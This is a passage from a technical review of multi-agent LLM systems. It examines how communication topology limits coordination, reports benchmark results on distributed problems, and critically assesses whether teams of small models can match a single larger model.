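Information travels at most one link per round, so after $r$ rounds a component can have information only from within $r$ links of it. This is the locality argument from the theory of distributed computing. A more capable model cannot get around this limit, because the missing information is not in its context. If the bank checker in the invoice system is three links away from the component that releases payments, and the system pays after two rounds, a warning about an unknown account arrives too late. The argument assumes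 that messages are the only channel, so a database that every component can read removes the limit.

Engineers use the same reasoning for machines that move. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) considers agents that bid for positions to visit. The number of rounds they need to reach agreement depends on the diameter of their communication graph, so a monitor checks that the diameter stays within a limit.

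The table compares five ways to connect 100 components, assuming that every component sends 500 tokens to each neighbour in every round. The two-level tree has a root, nine managers and ten workers under each manager.

| Arrangement | Longest distance | Links | Tokens the busiest component reads per round | Messages until everyone can have heard from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 99 | 99 | 1,000 | 19,602 |
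| Balanced binary tree | up to 12 | 99 | 1,500 | 2,376 |
| Two-level tree | 4 | 99 | 5,500 | 792 |
| Star | 2 | 99 | 49,500 | 396 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 4,950 | 49,500 | 9,900 |

A system with fewer links can need more messages. The chain has one fiftieth as many links as the complete graph but needs about twice as many messages, because it takes 99 rounds.

The star needs the fewest messages, but its hub must read 99 reports of 500 tokens, or 49,500 tokens, each round. If nobody trims the history, three rounds of reports exceed the roughly 128,000 tokens that a model such as Llama-3.1-8B accepts. In the complete graph, every component has this problem.

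The star also uses few tokens only because the hub summarizes. If it forwarded the other 98 reports in full to each of its 99 neighbours, the two rounds would move 4.9 million tokens, almost as many as the single round of the complete graph. When it summarizes, the others receive only what it kept. The two-level tree reduces the heaviest reading load to 5,500 tokens but makes each manager a bottleneck for its ten workers.

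### Can language models use the connections they have?

The locality argument sets an upper limit on what a network can do. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests how close language models come to that limit by giving groups of agents five classic problems from distributed computing. Each agent is a node in a graph and can write only to its neighbours.

- **Colouring:** each agent picks a group that none of its neighbours is in. There is one more group than the highest degree in the network, so a solution always exists.
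- **Matching:** agents pair up with neighbours until no two neighbours are both left single.
- **Vertex cover:** the agents choose coordinators so that every link has a coordinator at one end or both, and no coordinator is superfluous.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent declares itself the leader.
- **Consensus:** all agents announce the same value, 0 or 1.

Colouring, matching and vertex cover are local problems. When each agent has a limited number of neighbours, the number of rounds needed to solve them hardly grows with the number of agents. Leader election and consensus are global problems, and the number of rounds they need grows with the network's diameter.

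The main test used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Some were small-world networks, which have tight clusters and a few long-range links. Others were scale-free networks, which have a few hubs, and the rest were Delaunay graphs, which link points that are close together on a plane. The global problems ran for $2D+1$ rounds, and the local ones for four to six. A run counted as solved only if every agent's answer fitted. The table gives the share of solved runs for five of the ten models.

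| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 75% | 73% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 55% | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 36% | 16% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 12% | 22% | 86% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21% | 30% | 13% | 38% | 67% |

None of the ten models is known to have fewer than ten billion parameters, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-4.1 mini made a million correct moves in MAKER, where a program fixed every step in advance. In this test, agents using the same model had to work out a joint procedure themselves, and they coloured only 5% of the networks correctly.

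The models did better on the global problems than on the local ones, although the global ones need information from further away. This may be partly because the models can reach consensus, as AgentsNet defines it, without exchanging any messages. If every copy of a model picks 1 by default, the group has agreed. In the textbook version, each participant has a starting value and the group must settle on one of those values, which rules out this shortcut. In colouring, a shared default always fails because neighbours must choose different colours.

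Grötschla and colleagues tested larger networks, of 20 to 100 agents, only with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its success rate fell steadily as the networks grew and was close to zero on all five problems at 100 agents. The strict scoring explains some of this decline. If each agent independently gets its part right 95% of the time, all 16 agents in a small network succeed in 44% of runs, but all 100 in a large one succeed in only 0.6%. Transcripts from the smaller networks also show agents settling on a strategy too late to carry it out, or following one without telling their neighbours. Distance cannot explain the decline, because the agents had $2D+1$ rounds, enough for information to cross the network and come back.

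In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the three local problems on 15 networks of 16 agents. The models they tested included two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. An ordinary program following a standard distributed algorithm, with the same links and the same number of rounds, solved every case. Both small models made more errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper gives no success rates for them and says only that they "failed to solve all instances", which could mean that they solved none or that they missed some. Under either reading, the program's success shows that the connections were sufficient and that the failures came from the models.

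Telling the agents how to proceed helped some of them. Llama improved with every form of guidance, while Qwen hardly changed. Pseudocode for individual steps cut Gemini's typical number of conflicting links in colouring from two or three to less than one, but pseudocode for the whole algorithm made it worse at matching. Rachmut and colleagues also tried harder versions of the problems that require coordination across the whole network, such as colouring with only three colours. The program made errors on these too, and some groups of Gemini agents did better than a program that ran out of rounds partway through an exhaustive search. For a local problem with a known procedure, though, an operator should let code run the procedure and use the models only to read and write text.

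### Matching the graph to the task

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compares six structures with up to 100 agents on the AgentsNet problems. Every test used the same model, so the results do not show how a smaller model would behave.

Only the complete graph reached consensus consistently, in three rounds at every size. With 100 agents it used 2.6 million tokens, while a small-world network of the same size used 10.7 million over 15 rounds and failed to reach consensus. Chains quickly became impractical as agents were added. At $2D+1$ rounds, a chain of 16 agents needs 31 rounds and a chain of 50 needs 99, and the study excluded runs of more than 40 rounds.

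Orogat and colleagues conclude that agents in sparse networks did not receive enough information in time. But the limit of $2D+1$ rounds gave every agent's first message time to reach everyone. More likely, clusters of agents settled on a value early and did not change it when messages from elsewhere arrived. Even in the complete graph, where every agent could hear from all the others in one round, agents elected a leader only in very small groups.

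More links made some problems harder. On the matching problem, a complete graph of 50 agents scored 0.24, compared with 0.68 for a scale-free network and 0.80 for a hierarchy. When every agent can propose to every other, proposals collide more often. The complete graph also had only 3 rounds to resolve the collisions, while the others had 11 and 13, so the extra links may not be the only cause of its low score.

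On colouring, most structures scored above 0.9 even with 100 agents, while the result in AgentsNet was near zero, probably because the two studies measured different things. Orogat and colleagues scored the global problems as pass or fail, but seem to have given partial credit on local ones such as colouring.

All of these are puzzles on abstract graphs. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) points out that they do not test how agents behave in a business workflow, where a component might drop a constraint when passing on a request.

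### When the model outweighs the graph

Classical theory uses the graph to predict how fast a group agrees, as well as what can reach whom. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member of a group repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. Algebraic connectivity, which is low when a network splits easily into separate parts, determines how fast the group in this model agrees.

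Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested whether small models update in this way, using eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The experiment measured how strongly a model believed a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, by reading the probabilities it assigned to the digits of its answer. The model then saw another agent's position $x_j$ and moved from $x_i$ to $x_i'$. Its response has the weight

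$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

If a model's opinion is 0.4, its peer's is 0.8, and the model moves to 0.6, the weight is 0.5, which is ordinary averaging. If it moves to 0.9, the weight is 1.25 and its new opinion is more extreme than either starting opinion. If it moves to 0.3, the weight is −0.25 and it has moved away from its peer. Averaging allows only weights between 0 and 1, but across 73,080 exchanges the weights often fell outside that range.

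Dhayalkar then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules. Algebraic connectivity explained almost none of the variation in their final beliefs, which depended instead on the wording of the messages and each model's own drift. If every round of exchanges raises the average belief by 0.01, a population that starts at 0.2 reaches 1, or certainty, after 80 rounds, regardless of the graph that connects it. For four of the eight models, the populations became confident of false claims.

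The paper's title overstates this result. The agents all judged the same claim from general knowledge, and none held a fact that the others needed. Connections still matter when one does, because a payment component at the end of a chain has no account number until the earlier components pass it along. The study does show that, when small models discuss a question each could answer alone, an operator should measure how the model drifts before trying to improve the graph.

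### Does structure matter more than capability?

*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) argues that how agents are connected, rather than how capable they are, limits their collective behaviour. The study looks at higher-order interactions, in which three or more agents take part in one discussion instead of exchanging messages in pairs. It treats each discussion thread as a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of agents.

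Their main measure is the Hyperedge Irreducibility Score. For a thread $e$ with $k \ge 3$ members,

$$\text{HIS}(e) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |d(v_i) - d(v_j)|}{2\binom{k}{2}\,\bar d(e)}$$

where $d(v)$ is the number of threads that agent $v$ takes part in and $\bar d(e)$ is the average of that number over the members of the thread. If five members each take part in the same number of threads, the score is 1. If one of them takes part in six threads and the other four only in this one, it is 0.5. The busier the hub, the closer the score comes to 0. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents where 93.5% of posts get no reply, the average was 0.41. Among people meeting face to face at a conference it was 0.69.

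Lu and colleagues then tested 22 models from ten vendors, none known to have fewer than ten billion parameters. Groups of 8 to 24 agents, and later up to 100, discussed whether technical answers should always state a confidence level and use numbered reasoning. A program assigned the agents to threads in random pairs, in groups of three or five, or around one fixed hub. Within each round of experiments, each arrangement scored nearly the same with every model. They present this as evidence that structure is independent of capability.

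The definition of the score guarantees this result. The formula counts thread memberships, which the program assigned regardless of what the models wrote. The result for pairs, where all 22 models score 0, is even less informative because the score is undefined for threads with two members. The paper leaves the score blank for a set of company emails for that reason.

Under identical conditions, the share of agents that ended up supporting the proposal ranged from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4 and Seed-OSS-36B. Lu and colleagues infer that topology determines which outcomes a group can reach, while the model determines which one it does reach. But the same topology produced both extremes, so it ruled out neither of them. To establish that topology is the main constraint, they would have to show that rearranging the threads changes a group's behaviour more than replacing the model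 does.

The causal claim rests on 1,040 simulations of 100 agents that follow simple rules and use no language model. When 5% of agents favoured a norm at the start, it spread to 91% of a population that met in pairs and to under 2% of one that met in threes. When 15% favoured it at the start, it spread to 97% of the population that met in threes. However, the two populations also followed different rules for adopting the norm. In pairs, an agent had a 5% chance of adopting it at each contact with an adopter, while in threes, an agent adopted it only if both of the others already had. The simulations therefore cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of the rule.

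In a network where agents choose their own contacts, more capable models might form different connections, so it would be informative to find that the pattern of connections does not depend on capability. Moltbook is such a network, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that data from one platform cannot separate the agents' influence from that of the platform's feed and ranking.

### What experiments with people suggest

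Researchers have run similar tasks with people for two decades, and their results suggest ideas to test on components. In 2009 Michael Kearns and colleagues asked groups of 36 people to agree on one of two colours. Participants saw only their neighbours' choices and earned nothing unless the whole group agreed, but some earned more for one colour and some for the other. In certain networks, a minority in well-connected positions consistently brought the whole group to its preferred colour. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) uses a version of this game with 36 language models, which could show whether well-connected models have the same influence.

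A year later, Stephen Judd, Kearns and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found that long-range links made it easier for people to agree on one colour but harder to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. This fits the finding that consensus was reliable only on the complete graph, and it supports choosing the graph to suit the task.

Slow communication can also be useful. In simulations that David Lazer and Allan Friedman published in 2007, tightly connected groups copied the first good solution they found and stopped searching, while sparsely connected groups kept exploring several approaches and did better in the long run. In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported a similar advantage for partly connected groups of people in a task that involved combining separate discoveries. But in a 2012 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, people in well-connected networks did better at searching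 a map for the best location, although in theory slow networks should have had the advantage.

The hypothesis for components would be that sparse links help when a task has several promising approaches, different components start with different ones, and a test outside the group can identify the best result. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate made the answers of Qwen copies more alike, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But sparse links can only preserve existing disagreement, and copies of one small model may have very little.

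### Choosing a topology, and paying for the choice

The simplest way to connect agents is to fix a chain, star or tree in advance. Pruning methods such as AgentPrune and AgentDropout start with many links and remove those that seem redundant, sometimes along with whole agents. Other methods build a graph for each question. G-Designer and ARG-Designer, for example, train a separate network to select, based on the question, which agents take part and which agents each one sends messages to.

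Searching for a new graph every time uses many tokens. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TopoPrior, which is meant to reduce this token use by learning from earlier graphs. AgentDropout first produces a reference graph for each training question. A small network then learns to compress each question and its graph into a short list of numbers, and to rebuild the graph from them. For a new question, the network predicts the numbers from the text alone, selects roles from a fixed list and adds each link whose estimated probability exceeds 0.5. One of the existing methods then refines this draft.

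Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama3-8B, a small model, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Four existing methods averaged between 64.0% and 65.7%, and starting from TopoPrior's draft raised each by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. It also reduced the tokens used to answer questions by up to 40% across the settings they tested.

That saving excludes the tokens used to produce the reference graphs and the computation used to train the network. If producing one reference graph takes as many tokens as answering one question without TopoPrior, then even at the full 40% saving, the system must answer 2.5 new questions for every training question to offset the graphs, and more to offset the training. A firm that processes the same kinds of invoice every day could reach that point quickly, but one with occasional, varied tasks might never reach it. The MMLU comparison also includes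 no team with a fixed chain or star, so it does not show that a graph built for each question beats a sensible fixed one.

A permanent graph also makes access easier to control. The firm can leave out any direct link between the component that reads strangers' emails and the one that makes payments, then check the indirect routes between them once. If a program creates a new graph for each invoice, the firm has to explicitly forbid that link and check the indirect routes each time.

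## Whether arrangement can replace capable components

Building a system from cheap components makes sense only if it does work that would otherwise need a more capable model. Substitution means arranging weaker models so that together they match a more capable one. Whether this works depends on the task, the budget and the single model used for comparison, so a claim that omits any of these can't be tested.

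### What the claim has to specify

Let $Q(S, T, B)$ be the share of tasks of type $T$ that a system $S$ completes within a budget $B$. A system of weaker models substitutes for a single agent $L$, built on a more capable model, if

$$Q(S, T, B) \ge Q(L, T, B)$$

Comparing small models with a large one on an equal dollar budget favours the small models more than an equal token budget does, because their tokens are cheaper. The choice of large model matters as much, since one without a search tool is easy to beat on questions that require searching.

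Even when the inequality holds, the arrangement may not explain the team's performance. Suppose three small checkers match a large model on invoices, but one small checker with the same tools and the same total budget matches it too. Then the small model was good enough for the job, and the other two checkers added nothing. Showing that the arrangement helped requires a second comparison, between the team and a single agent built on the same small model.

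The case for replacing a capable model with several small ones has four premises: the task must divide into parts, a component must be able to do each part, something must be able to combine the results, and the benefits of coordination must outweigh its overhead. Each premise can fall slightly short, and the shortfalls add up. Suppose a large model processes 95% of invoices correctly. Four small components working in sequence, with nobody correcting their mistakes, match it only if each is right 98.7% of the time. At 98% each, the system gets 92% of invoices right. If each of the three handovers also loses a necessary detail 1% of the time, the system gets fewer than 90% right.

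The cost premise is easier to satisfy. In the invoice example, the centralized arrangement made about 26 model calls, 6.5 times as many as the single agent's 4. If small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve, as Belcak and colleagues estimate, a large single agent costs 1.5 to 4.6 times as much as the team, provided the calls are equally long. MAKER satisfied all four premises on the Towers of Hanoi, but only because its designers had fixed every step in advance.

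### Eight billion parameters against thirty-two

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with small models. Its centralized team has an orchestrator and three sub-agents that search the web, run Python code and read files. The sub-agents also write to a shared, structured memory, which holds the initial analysis of the question, the steps taken, the tool results and the sub-goals. Only the orchestrator reads this memory. The main comparison is between this team, with every component running on Qwen3-8B, and a single Qwen3-32B agent that calls the same tools itself.

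The benchmarks include GAIA, whose questions require searching, using attached files and calculating, and AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and each MuSiQue question requires several linked facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In every row, the model that plans the work also reasons in writing before it acts.

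| System | GAIA | AIME | GPQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8B model, no tools | 8.5 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| One 8B agent with tools | 21.8 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 13.0 |
| 8B team without structured memory | 21.8 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 18.0 |
| 8B team | 23.0 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 14.0 |
| One 32B agent with tools | 23.0 | 45.0 | 60.1 | 15.0 |

The team matched the 32B agent on GAIA, beat it on AIME and came close on the other two. On a fifth benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, no system scored above 6.5%. This counts as substitution under the first inequality, because a team of models below the ten-billion-parameter limit did roughly as well as a model four times the size of each.

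The second comparison, with a single 8B agent that had tools, is much less favourable to the team. On GAIA, the team answered 38 of 165 questions correctly (23.0%) and the single agent answered 36 (21.8%). On MuSiQue, the difference was also two questions, out of 200. Most of the improvement over the bare model came from the tools. Without the web searcher, the team's GAIA score fell to 13.3%.

The team beat the single 32B agent on AIME by only 6 problems out of 60, which could easily be chance, and the sub-agents had no part in that lead. When the orchestrator reasoned before acting, it made no tool calls on AIME, so one 8B model solved every problem that the team solved. On GPQA it made five calls across 198 questions. The memory seems to explain the AIME score, because without it the team fell to 36.7%, exactly what the bare 8B model scores. In a run without tool calls, the memory mainly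 lets the orchestrator reread its own initial analysis before it answers. Żywot and colleagues did not give the 32B agent the same second pass.

The sub-agents had their best result on MuSiQue, where the team without the memory scored 18.0%, higher than either single agent. A real benefit is plausible here because a model can delegate a search for linked facts in pieces, but the memory's harmful effect on this benchmark needs an explanation.

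The stronger evidence for the team is its speed. On the same two GPUs, the team took 8.5 seconds per question on average, against 34.3 for the 32B agent and 24.8 for the single 8B agent with tools. The single agents were slower largely because they reread their whole history at every step. Suppose an agent collects ten tool results of 1,000 tokens each. It reads 55,000 tokens of results before it answers, because the first result appears in ten prompts, the second in nine, and so on. In the team, a sub-agent reads each result once, and the orchestrator rereads only summaries. If each summary is 100 tokens long, the total is 15,500. A single agent could also keep summaries in place of full results, so an operator could get part of this saving without building a team.

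### The same thinking budget for both sides

Teams usually generate more text than single agents, and more text tends to improve answers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by setting the same limit on thinking tokens for both sides. Thinking tokens are those a model spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. A single agent received the whole allowance for one call. Five kinds of team had to divide it among their members:

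- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- **Subtask-parallel:** workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, then criticize each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

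The questions came from MuSiQue and FRAMES, a similar set, and the agents had no tools. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across models and datasets, and the best kind of team, debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap almost disappeared, with the single agent at 42.6% and parallel roles at 42.3%. Teams led clearly only at 100 tokens, a result Tran and Kiela discount because neither side produced useful reasoning. Most of that lead came from Google's Gemini models, whose interface controls thinking tokens only approximately.

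Their explanation uses the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that one component passes to the next. If the messages depend only on $C$, then

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that has $C$ could always write the messages itself and then decide as the next component would. The lowest error rate it could achieve is therefore no higher than the team's.

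This proves less than it seems to, because the inequality compares the best possible use of $C$ with the best possible use of $M$, and a real model makes the best use of neither. When a model writes out its reasoning from $C$ alone, the same inequality implies that the reasoning adds no information about the correct answer, yet it often improves the model's answer. A short, clear message can help a weak model in the same way. The inequality also doesn't apply when a component searches the web, because its message then contains facts that were never in $C$.

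Tran and Kiela acknowledged the first limitation and tested it by damaging the question text. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, while deleting them or adding irrelevant sentences produced no lasting one. Teams may therefore help when a model struggles to separate useful text from misleading text. Small models might start to struggle with less damage, but this is a guess because the smallest model in the study had 30 billion parameters.

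The study built each team from the same model as the single agent it was compared with, so it tested the effect of arrangement, not whether arrangement can replace a more capable model. Comparing its teams of a weaker model with a single stronger model gives a rough test of that second question. On FRAMES, the best team of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored 56.4% with 10,000 thinking tokens, while a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent scored 60.0% with 500. Teams of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reached at most 27.1%, while a single 70-billion-parameter model scored 42.7% with a twentieth of the thinking budget.

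Those questions require facts about the world, and a model that lacks a fact cannot get it from copies of itself. In the study by Żywot and colleagues, an 8B model matched a 32B one once both could search. If a small model fails because it lacks a fact, the operator should give it a source to consult before adding other models.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues made the widest comparison across tasks, testing nine commercial models in five arrangements on six benchmarks. One model was missing from two benchmarks because its developer had withdrawn it, which left 260 configurations. The tools and prompts were the same throughout, and each arrangement had an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the highest and lowest changes reported for teams, relative to that rate.

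| Benchmark | Single agent | Highest change | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralized | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralized | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralized | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralized |
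| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. An operator who adds agents without considering the task should expect almost no change on average, though any single case could bring large gains or large losses.

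The logs show why finance and planning differ so much. A question about a merger divides into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations. Three agents can research these at the same time, and the orchestrator needs only their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

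The extra turns needed for coordination explain the rest. A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Compared with a single agent, independent teams took 58% more turns, decentralized teams 263% more, centralized teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. If each arrangement can use 4,800 tokens, a single agent taking 7.2 turns has about 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team taking 44.3 turns has about 110. This reduction hurts performance most on planning problems that need long, connected reasoning.

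### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success from the capability of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. The best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from two coefficients. In the fitted model, the direct effect of adding agents is

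$$0.040 - 0.236\,P_{SA}$$

where $P_{SA}$ is the single agent's success rate in standardized units. The expression is zero at $P_{SA} = 0.170$, which corresponds to about 45%, and negative above that.

The threshold is plausible in principle, because a team has less to correct when one agent already does well. Its exact value is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie well to either side. The second coefficient is statistically significant in the basic analysis ($p = 0.004$), but not in a stricter one that accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark ($p = 0.105$).

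The paper nevertheless calls this saturation effect its most robust finding, because the coefficient on the single-agent score passes the stricter analysis. But that coefficient is positive, which means only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. A related term that also passes supports the effect better, because it suggests that the arrangements most prone to spreading errors lose more when the single agent is already good.

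The table contains exceptions to the 45% rule in both directions. Decentralized teams gained a little on Workbench, although the single agent scored far above 45%. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored below 45%, but centralized teams did worse. Kim and colleagues report that the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

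The full model explains only about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held out of the fitting (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A version that uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed coordination measures add little. The full model is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But in tests of three newer language models on web research, it predicted every time that the hybrid arrangement would be best, and a centralized or decentralized team always did better.

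The numbers may not carry over to small models, but the difference between finance and planning probably will, because it depends on how much each part of the task needs to know about the others. Small models usually score below the 45% threshold on such tasks, so they have more room to improve, but this is encouraging only if they can use the help.

### Which component has to be capable

The two studies have opposite implications for where an operator who can afford only one strong model in a team should put it. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator determines how well the system does and that the sub-agents' size hardly matters. Kim and colleagues conclude that capable sub-agents matter more than a capable orchestrator.

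With a reasoning 8B orchestrator, the team in the first study scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7B sub-agents, 23.0% with 8B and 23.6% with 32B, a difference of one question. When the orchestrator did not reason, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%, so weak sub-agents did hurt a team without a good plan. In one logged task, which asked about a line in an online video, the orchestrator without reasoning called a video tool that did not exist and repeated the call 15 times until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it detected that the tool was missing and found the line with one web search.

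This is strong evidence for letting the orchestrator reason, but weak evidence for making it larger. With reasoning switched on for every model and 8B sub-agents, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8% and the 32B orchestrator scored 21.2%. The paper's term "orchestrator capacity" combines model size and reasoning, which an operator pays for separately.

The opposing evidence is more limited. Kim and colleagues built centralized teams for web research from a strong and a weak model by the same developer, then swapped the two models' roles.

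| Developer | Strong orchestrator, weak sub-agents | Weak orchestrator, strong sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

Teams with strong sub-agents did better in all three pairs, but by only two to five points on a test of 100 tasks. Each mixed team did worse than a team made up entirely of the stronger model, by 13 to 19 points for OpenAI and Google. The Anthropic comparison is uncertain because the paper gives the all-strong team's score as 43% in one place and 32% in another.

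The division of work could explain the disagreement. In the first study, a sub-agent answers one concise request in a single call, so the orchestrator makes nearly every decision. In the second, each sub-agent can take up to three steps per round and has to decide what to search for, which pages to trust and when to stop. A weak model in that role makes poor decisions that are hidden from the orchestrator. If so, capable models are needed wherever the system makes its difficult decisions, whether in the orchestrator or the sub-agents. A test would keep the models fixed and move decisions from the orchestrator to the sub-agents, which neither study did.

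### Assigning models to roles by measurement

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the general question with a search. Its method, UniMASO, chooses the prompt and model for each role together. For each candidate, it evaluates how well the component does its own job, how the change affects the components that use its output, and whether the final answer improves. It discards any candidate that another beats on both quality and cost. It then proposes changes for the whole team, because a change that helps one role can hurt the next.

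The pool contained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and two larger DeepSeek models. On five benchmarks, the mixed team averaged 70.40, against 69.79 for a team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most expensive model, in every role. The mixed team cost 85.2% less to run. Roles evidently differ in how much capability they need, which fits the explanation above, but these averages alone don't show which roles need the strong model.

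The saving looks different when compared with the cost of running a single agent. The table gives average scores and running costs, with costs measured in millions of tokens weighted by each model's price.

| System | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Team of 4B models, optimized prompts | 60.36 | 6.1 |
| Team of 9B models, optimized prompts | 64.00 | 12.2 |
| One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent | 66.68 | 31.5 |
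| One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, optimized prompt | 68.25 | 30.7 |
| Mixed team (UniMASO) | 70.40 | 30.9 |
| Team of DeepSeek-V4-Pro models, optimized prompts | 69.79 | 208.3 |

The mixed team costs about the same as a single strong agent with a well-chosen prompt and scores two points higher. Most of the 85.2% comes from the poor value of the all-strong team. These figures also exclude the cost of the search, which an operator has to recover by running the system often enough.

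For systems made only of small models, the first two rows matter most. The 9B team came within three points of the plain DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent at less than 40% of the cost, but its results varied widely by task. On function calling, which means translating a request into a correctly formatted command, the 9B team scored 91.4% and the large agent 92.8%. On programming problems, they scored 25.2% and 36.6%. Cai and colleagues did not report results for a single 9B agent, so it is unclear from their results how much of the 9B team's success came from working as a team.

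### Adding agents

*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can be too weak to benefit from being part of a larger team. The study tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on terminal tasks, mainly using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two cheap OpenAI models of unpublished size. The agents worked in sequence and passed on short summaries. The team of three had a solver, a tester that could send the work back, and a summarizer. The team of five added an approver and an explorer, which inspected the environment first. The team of seven also had a planner, separate from the solver, and an agent that refined the solution.

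Larger teams were more accurate only when the underlying model exceeded a minimum level of capability. Accuracy peaked at five agents and then fell, partly because the largest teams ran out of time. Running costs grew roughly in proportion to team size, and results varied considerably between runs.

These gains seem to contradict the 19.2% loss that Kim and colleagues found for centralized teams on the same benchmark. But Kim and colleagues held the reasoning budget fixed, so each extra agent left fewer tokens for the others, while Sander and colleagues let token use rise with team size. Their result shows that a team can use a larger budget to get better results, but not that it beats a single agent given the same budget. The teams differed in roles as well as size, so the benefit of five agents may come from exploring before acting.

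Under a fixed budget, the limit may come earlier. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns to the number of agents $n$ as

$$2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that each agent has too little room to reason beyond three or four agents. Yet in their own tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the formula can't serve as a general rule.

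The two studies suggest that teams help models in a middle range of ability. A model that is too weak cannot follow the division of work or use a tester's criticism, and a team adds little to one that can already do the job alone. For small models, the lower limit is the greater concern, and it will differ from task to task. An operator can look for this limit by adding one tester to one solver and measuring whether the solver's second attempt is better than its first.

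### Combining answers without a discussion

The arrangements so far depend on models understanding one another's messages, which *SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found to be a poor assumption for weaker models. The paper tested debate and two other discussion methods on mathematics and science questions. With strong models such as GPT-4o, discussion generally beat the best single member of the group, by up to 2%. With Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B, discussion never beat the best member, and accuracy fell by as much as 5.5%. The paper attributes 59.5% of the failures to groupthink, in which models reinforced an incorrect line of reasoning.

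The paper's alternative, SLM-MUX, removes the discussion between models. Each model answers the question several times, and a program selects the model whose own answers agree most often. Suppose one model answers A, A, B and another answers B, C, A. The first gave the same answer twice, while the second gave three different answers, so the system returns A. If two models are equally consistent, the program selects the one that was more accurate on a set of practice questions.

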